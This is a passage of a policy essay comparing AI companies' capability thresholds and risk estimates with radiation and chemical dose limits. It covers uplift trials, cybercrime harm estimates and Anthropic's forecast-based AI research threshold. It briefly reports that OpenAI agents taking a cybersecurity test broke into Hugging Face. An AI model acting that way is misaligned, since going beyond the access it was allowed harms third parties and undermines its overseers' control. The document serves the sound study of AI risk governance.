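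When a model reaches a capability threshold, Google DeepMind reviews its safety case, a detailed argument that the model's risks are manageable, before release. For thresholds on AI research capabilities, it also reviews the safety case before large-scale use inside the company.

At OpenAI, a High rating for biology triggers security controls and, for models released outside the company, safeguards against misuse. The 2025 framework also defined a Critical level but, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, did not specify the response to a Critical rating. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be Critical for cyber. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first at that level, and announced stronger safeguards for the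 model's release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising the framework at the same time, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

### From test scores to real help

Evaluators usually start with a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. For cyberattacks, one of the most realistic is a simulated company network in which an AI agent is scored on how far it gets through 32 steps. Anterola and colleagues call this benchmark the best public proxy for the abilities described in the companies' thresholds, but not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. One reason is that every agent starts with the same access to the network, which makes scores comparable but leaves out the work of breaking in.

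Testing a capable model can do damage, whereas reading a radiation badge doesn't expose anyone to more radiation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI cited this break-in and Astra's abilities when it tightened its safeguards.

Benchmarks measure what a model can do alone, so companies often rely on people's judgement to estimate what it changes in the world. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated AI research was low, based partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The survey was small, with coarse questions and problematic framing, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers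 to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the model, is better evidence of uplift, the increase in people's success that comes from using a model. The most informative trial in biology so far is probably *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of practical laboratory tasks. Everyone could use the internet, but only one of the two groups could also use AI models. The researchers registered their plan beforehand, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

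Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the whole series, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, which had scored well on biology benchmarks without turning novices into competent laboratory workers. It is weak evidence that there was no uplift. If AI doubled the completion rate from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the formula used earlier for radiation studies. That is more than five times as many as this trial had. The trial also provides little evidence about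 the models of late 2026, or about experienced teams, for whom Anthropic's higher threshold is meant.

A trial measuring how much an AI model helps its users goes out of date sooner than a study of radiation workers, because the developer may replace the model before anyone has finished analysing the results. Richardson and colleagues could pool records from several decades because a gray of radiation had much the same effect in 1960 as in 2000.

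Even a large, recent trial would not show how many people want to cause harm, or how often someone who succeeds in a laboratory would also succeed outside it. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the expected-harm method they used for cyberattacks to biology, but found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold.

### What risk do the companies accept?

All the leading developers have signed the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set thresholds at which risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. To do this properly, a company would need to choose a tolerable level of risk, R*.

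In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. The thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" and "acceptable", with no measurable condition.

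These scores are based on documents, not behaviour, and assigning them takes judgement, so a difference of a few points between two companies means little. Several companies have since changed their frameworks. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports in which it has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk, but its policy still contains no figure for how much risk would be too much.

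Lawmakers have come closer to a number. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to mitigate catastrophic risks, which the laws define by their contribution to either of two outcomes:

- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 counts property damage per incident rather than per year. These figures specify how severe a harm must be, but not how likely. No number in the definition distinguishes a model with a one-in-ten chance of contributing to 60 deaths from a model with a one-in-a-million chance. OSHA's figure of 1 in 1,000 had an accidental origin, but it is a probability, so people can compare it with an estimate and argue about it.

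The companies do not necessarily use the lawmakers' level of severity either. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic" in the plain sense and addresses statutory definitions in separate documents. For novel biological and chemical weapons, it means events at least comparable to Covid-19, which killed millions of people, roughly 100,000 times the statutes' figure of 50. A safeguard that is adequate for one definition might be irrelevant to the other.

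SB 53 also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Stelling and colleagues explain that a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Showing that a company missed a stated number is much easier than showing that it failed to act "as appropriate".

Some companies also compare the risks from their models with those that other AI systems already pose. Anthropic uses the term *marginal risk analysis* for the argument that its own models add relatively little to those existing risks. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant.

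The argument is sound for a single company deciding whether stopping would help. But it cannot limit the total risk, because ten companies could each correctly conclude that they add little to the risk from the other nine. AI has no equivalent of the radiation limit on a person's total dose from all sources.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies, and would put speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". This raises the question of how small the risks would have to be, which the ICRP and OSHA had to answer, well or badly, before they could defend a limit.

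### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI research. It based the decision on its expectations for future models and on its overall rate of progress, although it had not observed the required acceleration in its current models.

Under its policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met if it can "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The normal rate means both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

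Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, together worth 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computation. A year at double the rate would bring 9 × 9 = 81 times as much. If the rate rises by a factor of a, the year's gain in this example is 9ᵃ.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models as of 15 July. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's evaluators had access to a private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97 (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In the example above, the year's gain would then be 76-fold instead of 81-fold.

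METR therefore thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. The threshold is an early warning, so a developer can cross it while the risk is still low, just as a worker who slightly exceeds a dose limit is in little more danger than before.

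*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's wider investigation, which estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3. With Anthropic's example as the baseline, the ends of that interval correspond to 17-fold and 729-fold gains in a year. The threshold lies well inside the interval, so the estimate could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. Ajeya Cotra read the same public report and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic already had. She works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the private data.

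Anthropic changed its own account over about two weeks, in documents for its planned sale of shares:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 9 November | Its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
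| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall progress |

The 9 November statement comes from the system card, the technical report published with the model. It is consistent with the next day's statement because one concerns a single model and the other a trend across models. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

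A company has good reason to act on a forecast, because the research that produced the new models is already finished by the time benchmarks show that progress has sped up. If it waited for the results, it would always add safeguards late. Radiation safety staff also estimate the dose from a job before anyone starts it, but they can later check the estimate against the dose recorded by the worker's badge. Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them or when, so outsiders will find it hard to check its forecast even afterwards.

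METR saw some of the forecasts but could not publish them. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. This may well be true, and it creates a conflict that dose limits do not have, because publishing nuclear workers' doses does not help anyone build a more dangerous reactor.

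Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop or slow down. The company plans to log all its critical internal AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. It will also pursue ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically, and improve its own attempts to break its safeguards until they outperform those of paid outsiders. It promises to report on all of this, subject to external review.

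It is unclear whether the November determination triggers Anthropic's requirement for external review. The company must obtain a full external review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses this threshold. The determination was about a trend, and the company's latest assessment of a particular model found that it had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.

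The threshold had also changed during the year. In February, Anthropic judged its model Claude Opus 4.6 against an earlier version of the threshold. It decided that the model did not cross it, but warned that this was difficult to rule out with confidence. The August report lists an updated definition, which may well be better because it covers acceleration short of full automation, something METR had criticised Anthropic for neglecting. But because the definition changed, the February and November decisions are not directly comparable.

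### When less computation is enough

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He attributed more of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms than to extra computation.

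This is a problem for laws that use computation as a surrogate. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so some models that were among the most advanced of their time did not legally count as frontier models. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is ten times lower and could still cover many of them, but better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold. If efficiency tripled every year, as in Anthropic's example, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations to produce would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, and less than the EU's threshold early in the third year.

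Scientists revise their estimates of the risk from a sievert of radiation, but the actual relationship between dose and risk stays much the same. In contrast, the risk associated with a given amount of computation rises each year, so a fixed limit allows more risk each year without anybody deciding that it should. Lawmakers could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would subject more harmless models to it.

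Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high. The company that pays for the computation can easily measure it, but outsiders have to estimate it, so a regulator who wants to use the figure needs the right to demand it from the company.

Computation can still be useful as a first filter, which is the only use that Koessler and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum proposed for it. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers use it to run experiments and to train the final model, so a company's total supply may be a better guide to how fast its research can accelerate than the size of any one training run.

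## Can a capability threshold be calculated from a tolerable risk?

The ICRP could check its dose limit for workers against the lifetime risk it thought a worker could tolerate and the extra risk per sievert. An AI developer could do a similar calculation if it had chosen a tolerable risk and knew how risk rises with a model's capabilities. Several researchers have tried to supply the missing estimates, with the most success for cyberattacks and the least for biological weapons.

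### From harm back to capability

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, such as a maximum number of extra expected deaths a year. Analysts then build a *risk model* of how an AI model's abilities could lead to that harm, including who might misuse the AI model, what they would have to do, and what defences they would meet. The analysts use the risk model to look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold unless the company added safeguards, and the company sets its capability threshold at that level.

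The right number for a risk threshold depends on how much it covers. US rocket-launch rules once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. The rules later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the old total of 90. An AI company with separate limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons would likewise have to consider the total risk they allow.

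Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, and they also have practical advantages for regulators. A rule that limits risk leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards, so it doesn't lock in the methods in use when it was written. It also makes risk estimates harder to ignore, because decisions depend on them.

The main objection is still that nobody can estimate the risk reliably, partly because developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points. A company that is allowed to release a model only if the estimated risk is low also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different stages of an attack, which would make it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate.

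Others object that a general-purpose technology has too many consequences for its maker to foresee or answer for. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts handle the same problem by limiting which consequences count. They also agree that people will differ on how much risk is acceptable, but point out that companies already decide this implicitly whenever they release a model.

They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Crossing one might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, without automatically blocking the release. A company could also leave a capability threshold unchanged despite an unfavourable risk estimate, if it had good reason to distrust the estimate. This flexibility makes sense while the estimates are poor, but it also makes it easy for companies to discard estimates they don't like.

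### An invented example

For attacks that people carry out with a model's help, Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm in a year as

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. They multiply this difference by an exposure factor, s, which is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's service, higher if anyone can download it, and lower if access is restricted.

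Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at some kind of attack, that each success does $10 million of damage, and that a regulator will tolerate $50 million of extra harm a year. If a publicly available model changes only the success rate, the largest tolerable increase is

$50 million ÷ (1,000 × $10 million) = 0.005,

or 0.5 percentage points. With 10,000 attempts a year, it is only 0.05 points. A model that exactly meets the limit in the first case exceeds it tenfold in the second, although its abilities are the same.

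AI can also increase harm by increasing the number of attempts, even if each is no more likely to succeed. If 2% of attempts succeed with or without AI, and the model leads to 1,000 more attempts, the extra harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $10 million, or $200 million, which is four times the tolerance.

A regulator could not check such a limit by experiment. A trial would need about 14,000 people in each group to distinguish a success rate of 2.5% from 2%, and about 1.2 million in each to distinguish 2.05% from 2%, calculated with the formula used earlier for radiation studies. The laboratory trial of novices had only 153 people in total. Evaluators therefore have to test the model itself and estimate from its score how much it would help attackers. That estimate requires a way to link score to risk, just as the ICRP's risk coefficient links dose to risk.

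### The cyber estimate

Anterola and colleagues fill in the formula for cybercrime, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. They start from a published estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure, and estimate how many more attempts AI would bring to each. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, 20% more with it, and a 12% success rate for the additional attempts, at $10,000 each:

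80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion.

The ten kinds total $67.9 billion a year if the model is open to the public. The other figures in the table depend on who has access.

| Who can use the model | Exposure factor | Extra harm a year | Range, as the $500 billion varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 2 | $136 billion | $27–272 billion |
| The public, through the developer's service | 1 | $68 billion | $14–136 billion |
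| The public, with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39 billion | $8–79 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.3 billion | $0.06–0.6 billion |
| The developer's own staff | about 0 | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues say openly that they chose the number of attempts, success rates and losses for the ten kinds of attack so that the harms would add up to $500 billion. They describe many of their values as illustrative priors, meaning starting assumptions that evidence should replace, and they cite no source for the exposure factors. The ranges in the table reflect only the uncertainty about the total cost of cybercrime, so they are much too narrow.

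The $67.9 billion estimate could be too high or too low. It leaves out defenders' use of AI, though nearly three-quarters of the total comes from mass crimes such as phishing, against which Anterola and colleagues think such defences are most mature. If defenders prevented 75% of that part, about $31 billion would remain. But the estimate also counts only additional attempts. If AI raised the success rate of the existing 80 million phishing attempts from 10% to 12%, that alone would add $16 billion.

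Anterola and colleagues use a success rate of 60% for attacks on company networks, because Mythos Preview completed the 32-step simulated attack in six of ten runs. They also take the chances of success at each phase of an attack from an earlier study of ransomware and multiply them to get 8.4%. They leave the sevenfold gap between the two estimates as an open question.

A more basic problem is that the estimate hardly depends on the ability the threshold is supposed to limit. For a model that never completes the simulated attack, the method still gives an estimated harm of $49.9 billion a year, because most of the harm comes from cruder crimes that the test does not measure. If the tolerance were $1 billion a year, the reference figure that Anterola and colleagues use, public access would be unacceptable at every score on this test. Restricting Mythos Preview to vetted users, by contrast,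 cuts the estimate about 200-fold. On these assumptions, a regulator should care more about who can use a model than about its score, and cannot derive a test threshold from the tolerance.

Anterola and colleagues do propose a threshold, but they justify it differently. A company would have to add safeguards if its model completed the whole simulated attack even once, with the computing budget and number of runs fixed in advance. No model had done so before 2026, and they consider that change significant whatever the dollar figures turn out to be.

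The rule uses a confidence interval so that it will not depend on one lucky run. However, the specified interval lies above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 runs and 92% in 50, so whoever chose the number of runs would largely decide the result.

### Why biology has no number

Analysts can correct a cyber estimate using breach reports and recorded losses. For biological weapons, as Anterola and colleagues explain, they have no observed value for the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm, because the rate of successful, sophisticated attacks in modern times is effectively zero. But thirty years without such an attack would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly probability above about 10%, and would provide little evidence about the risk in years when attackers had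 better tools.

Tests of AI models do not fill the gap. An attack has several stages, and the chance of completing it is the product of the chances of completing each stage. Suppose somebody has a 50% chance of working out a plan and a 1% chance of carrying it out. Perfect help with planning raises the overall chance only from 0.5% to 1%, because the person still lacks the practical skill to carry out the plan. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, and the leading models already score near the maximum on some of them. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole process, that outside researchers have validated, and that is still hard enough to distinguish between the best models.

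They therefore describe the evidence that a biological threshold would need, mainly expert estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest stages. They also warn that laboratory automation and specialised design software are reducing the practical obstacles, so a low estimate made today might soon be out of date.

### The missing risk coefficient

The nearest thing to a risk coefficient for AI is a method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025). They consider the relationship between capability and risk too complex to derive one directly from the other, so they ask experts to estimate how the two are related. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each, they ask how likely a certain criminal group would be to succeed at a certain step of an attack if that task were the hardest a model could reliably do. Joining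 the answers gives a curve that relates benchmark score to probability of success. A computer then combines the curves for all the steps, with the experts' uncertainty, into a range for the yearly damage.

The output has the form a regulator needs, such as 90% confidence that a model above a given score would cause more than $1 billion of expected damage a year. But the curve is based on experts' opinions. One scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know enough about both AI and the field of attack. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by falsifying three of twelve probabilities, and the reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small, and although it shows that a specialist can spot an odd figure, it doesn't show that the other figures are right.

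| | Radiation | AI-assisted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity limited | Dose a person receives | A model's score or level of ability |
| Evidence of harm | Cancers among survivors with known doses | Some cybercrime losses; no biological catastrophes |
| Risk without the exposure | Cancer registers | A tenfold range for cybercrime; effectively no data for biology |
| Link to harm | 4.2% detriment per sievert for workers | Expert judgement, separately for each scenario |
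| Does the link change? | Slowly, if at all | Yes, as attackers and defenders adapt |
| Tolerable risk | About 5% lifetime detriment for workers in 1990 | No figure in the leading companies' frameworks |

AI risk modelers have no data comparable to the health records of atomic-bomb survivors. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists who found no way to check estimates of catastrophic AI risk against outcomes. Insurers can test a flood model against flood records, but waiting for AI catastrophes to test a risk model would defeat the model's purpose.

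Researchers can partly check a risk model against losses from ordinary cybercrime. If the model predicted ten times as much damage and losses stayed flat, Murray and colleagues would take that as significant evidence against it. But incident records often omit whether the attacker used AI, and as criminals come to use AI routinely, researchers will find hardly any attacks made without it for comparison.

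The link between capability and risk also changes, because attackers change tactics when defenders fix a weakness. Radiation limits don't have this problem, since changing a limit doesn't change how cells repair DNA. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to turn thresholds described in words into measurable ones. Jackson and colleagues explain that such a network can include defences, but in its standard form cannot represent attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other. Adding those responses means guessing more numbers. Analysts could instead update simpler models often, but workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

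Most risk models also cover only part of the danger. Murray and colleagues count 560 combinations of attacker, target and method in cybercrime alone, and select a few to represent the rest. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds. An underestimate does little damage when comparing two safeguards, but it is a serious fault when a company uses it to set a limit, because the threshold would be too high.

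### One large loss instead of many small ones

The expected-harm formula treats five successful attacks costing $10 million each as equal to a one-in-a-million chance of a $50 trillion disaster, because both have an expected cost of $50 million. For radiation, an average is a reasonable summary, since one worker's cancer does not cause another's, and the number of cancers among many workers will be fairly close to the expected number. With a rare catastrophe, the loss in any given year is never close to the average. It is zero in almost every year, which makes the estimate look too cautious, and far above the estimate in a year when the catastrophe happens.

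Regulators in other industries often handle this by setting separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. AI developers therefore cannot simply copy an accepted figure. Murray and colleagues advise modelling extreme losses separately, because their method probably understates them.

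### Safeguards and rivals

A given dose of radiation adds about the same risk for a worker regardless of the doses other companies' workers receive, whereas the harm an AI model adds depends on what attackers could have used instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers measure this marginal risk against inconsistent baselines. For its lower biological threshold, for instance, OpenAI compares a novice using its model with one using the tools available in 2021.

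An advantage of a fixed baseline is that it counts small increases in harm cumulatively. Suppose each new model adds $40 million of harm compared with the one before, and the tolerance is $50 million. If the baseline moves with every release, ten models in a row can pass while the total rises by $400 million. If the baseline is a fixed year, the second model would fail. Koessler and colleagues also warn that counting rivals' expected models in the baseline could let each company behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

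Safeguards complicate the calculation in the same way. In the invented example, vetting that cut exposure to a tenth would raise the tolerable increase in success from 0.5 to 5 percentage points. That threshold would be valid only while the vetting worked. If somebody stole the model, exposure would rise and the threshold would be too high, even though the model had not changed.

### Does radiation protection meet this standard?

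Radiation protection also assumes that the linear no-threshold model (LNT) holds at low doses. Nobody can test this assumption, but regulators keep it because they need some estimate of the risk. An AI developer could argue that a rough curve drawn by experts should be accepted for the same reason.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a similar demand from the opposite side in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They think artificial superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, and that a company should publish its estimate of the risk, even if it is a guess, and update it. Critics can then dispute the estimate, whereas they would find little to dispute in a company's promise to address the risks it has identified.

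This is a good argument for publishing estimates, but a weaker one for deriving a limit from them. LNT estimates risk between zero extra dose, which adds no risk, and higher doses, at which researchers have counted the cancers. AI estimates extrapolate from weaker models and smaller harms that people have seen to stronger models and catastrophes that nobody has seen, so there is no measurement at the high end to constrain them. Cybercrime is a partial exception, because losses occur every year and researchers could use them to gradually correct the estimates for common attacks. Something like a risk coefficient is most likely to emerge there.

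### A duty below the threshold

A model just below a capability threshold is almost as dangerous as one just above it, but the threshold places no requirements on its developer. Radiation protection addresses the same problem by requiring doses to be kept as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Koessler and colleagues describe a version, used in many industries, that has two risk thresholds. Above the upper threshold, the risk is unacceptable. Between the two, a company must reduce the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Below the lower threshold, the company doesn't have to reduce the risk further.

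*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) recommended a duty of this kind for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's draft law would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". That wording sets no stopping point, and neither did the ICRP's "lowest possible level" of 1954.

An AI version of the duty to minimise dose would have to apply to expected harm rather than capability. Workers gain nothing from the dose itself, so a lower dose is better if reducing it has no drawbacks. But customers pay AI companies for capability, so a duty to minimise it would oblige developers to make worse products. Developers can reduce expected harm through filters, monitoring, vetting and security against theft.

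Developers would then need only a rough estimate of how much harm each safeguard prevents. Suppose that a model is expected to add $40 million of harm a year, within the tolerance of $50 million, and that monitoring that costs $1 million a year would halve that harm. The monitoring is worth buying even if the harm estimate is seven times too high, because it would still prevent about $2.9 million a year. A further safeguard that cost $30 million and was expected to prevent $1 million of harm would not be worth buying even if the estimate were seven times too low. The same sevenfold error could badly misplace a capability threshold. Jackson and colleagues make the related point that two risk models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still produce the same ranking of safeguards.

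Somebody would still have to measure how well the safeguards work. Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would need, including how often vetting admits people with false identities, how often users get around the filters, and how well the company protects the model from theft. Some of these figures may not be public. A regulator would also have to put a price on harm, as the NRC does for radiation, and account for the burden on legitimate users, such as security researchers whose requests the filters block. Without an agreed stopping point, companies could apply the duty as unevenly as the NRC found its licensees applying ALARA.

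This kind of weighing is difficult for catastrophic risks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that the severity would appear to be infinite if releasing a model carried even a negligible chance of human extinction. It suggests that a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable eases the problem, but the duty can't do this on its own. No safeguard is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so the developer would have to keep adding safeguards forever. The duty would need an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, set by someone with the authority to do so, just as the ICRP keeps dose limits alongside ALARA.

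## Can safety margins stand in for missing AI risk estimates?

When toxicologists cannot estimate a chemical's risk, they set a limit by dividing an apparently harmless dose by a safety margin. AI regulators could try applying a similar margin to capability. This approach is most tempting for biological weapons, where Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any numerical threshold. Anthropic used a numerical margin in its first safety policy, in 2023, and dropped it a year later.

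### From a rat study to an uplift trial

The natural point of departure for AI would be the highest capability at which a good study found no meaningful uplift. Uncertainty factors would then allow for the ways such a study can make a model look safer than it is. The table sets out an invented scheme of this kind to test the comparison. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not set their thresholds this way. Anthropic modelled its original safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials.

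| What the factor would allow for | Why a study might miss it | Nearest toxicological factor |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities that testing failed to bring out | Better prompts, tools or further training may get more out of the same model | Incomplete data |
| The gap between test and world | Attackers may have more time, money and equipment than people in a trial | Animal to human |
| Variation among users | Some people get far more help from a model than the average participant | Variation among people |
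| Progress before the next test | The developer keeps improving the model | Short study to lifetime |

The factor for users looks most like its toxicological counterpart, but gaps in its coverage could harm more people. By one estimate, the standard factor of 10 for human variation fails to cover 162 people per million. If an AI factor left out the same share, about 16,000 of a model's 100 million users would get more help from it than the factor allowed for. Few of them would want to hurt anyone, but a single successful attacker could harm a great many others, whereas a person whom a chemical limit fails to protect falls ill themselves.

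A study can also fail to detect uplift because it is too small. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes two ways to judge a result. A developer can check whether the average estimate of uplift is below the threshold or, more strictly, whether the upper end of the confidence interval is. Suppose "meaningful" uplift meant doubling a novice's chance of success. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices estimated a 1.4-fold increase, with an interval reaching 2.62, so the models it tested would pass the first check and fail the second.

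When the interval overlaps the threshold, Raman and colleagues recommend a larger study. The stricter check has the same merit as the lower bound on a benchmark dose, because a developer gains nothing by running a small trial.

### Margins that companies have used

In 2023 Anthropic worried that a model might become dangerous between two tests, since testing took a long time and models grew in large steps. It therefore designed its tests to give an early warning, aiming for a sixfold gap in "effective compute" between the warning and the level of real concern. (Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computation.) It also promised to test after every fourfold increase, so a model that fell just short of a warning at one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the level of concern.

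That buffer mainly covered progress before the next test. The policy also allowed for hidden abilities by counting any that someone could bring out of a model by spending up to 1% of its training cost.

A fixed multiple provides less time as progress speeds up. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's later example, a sixfold increase takes about ten months. If progress were twice as fast, it would take about five.

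Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024. It still regarded a precise buffer as a goal, but judged the science of testing "not currently mature enough" to determine its size. The company instead had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold and estimate informally how further scaling would change the results. It also began to allow six months of improvements after training between full assessments instead of three, because teams working to the shorter interval had put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. Its current policy requires a risk report every three to six months and contains no numerical margin.

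Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a precautionary default, which the company applied in May 2025. A model needed stricter safeguards if it reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was "sufficiently far below" one. Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 required those safeguards, so it released the model with them. The safeguards were ready because the company had started work on them when its best model did not need them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

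This default resembles toxicology's uncertainty factor for incomplete data. Claude Opus 4 got stricter treatment because the evidence about it was weaker, although no one had shown it to be too dangerous. But toxicologists can set their factor at 3 or 10, whereas the default applied in full or not at all. Anthropic itself also decided how far below a threshold a model had to be.

Google has used a margin as a signal to start preparing. In 2025 its model Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level, as Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) recount in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. Google thought a revised version might reach that level within months and sped up its work on safeguards.

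Outsiders have proposed other margins. Raman and colleagues suggest stopping well short of human expertise, perhaps halfway, particularly for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw them later. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), tentatively puts a hundredfold gap between two of a company's safety levels. If the higher level began at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the lower one would begin at 1 in a million. The number matches the toxicologists' 100, but IAPS applies it to a risk, so a company would still need the risk estimate that a margin is supposed to replace.

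The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires developers who sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for abilities that tests failed to bring out, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around. These requirements cover much of the invented scheme above, but the Code does not set the size of the margin.

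### A two-hour limit

Applying a safety margin means dividing a measured quantity, and the best-known candidate for AI is METR's *time horizon*. METR gives AI models a large set of tasks that people have also attempted, and grades each task by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. A model with an eight-hour horizon completes about half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person a full working day.

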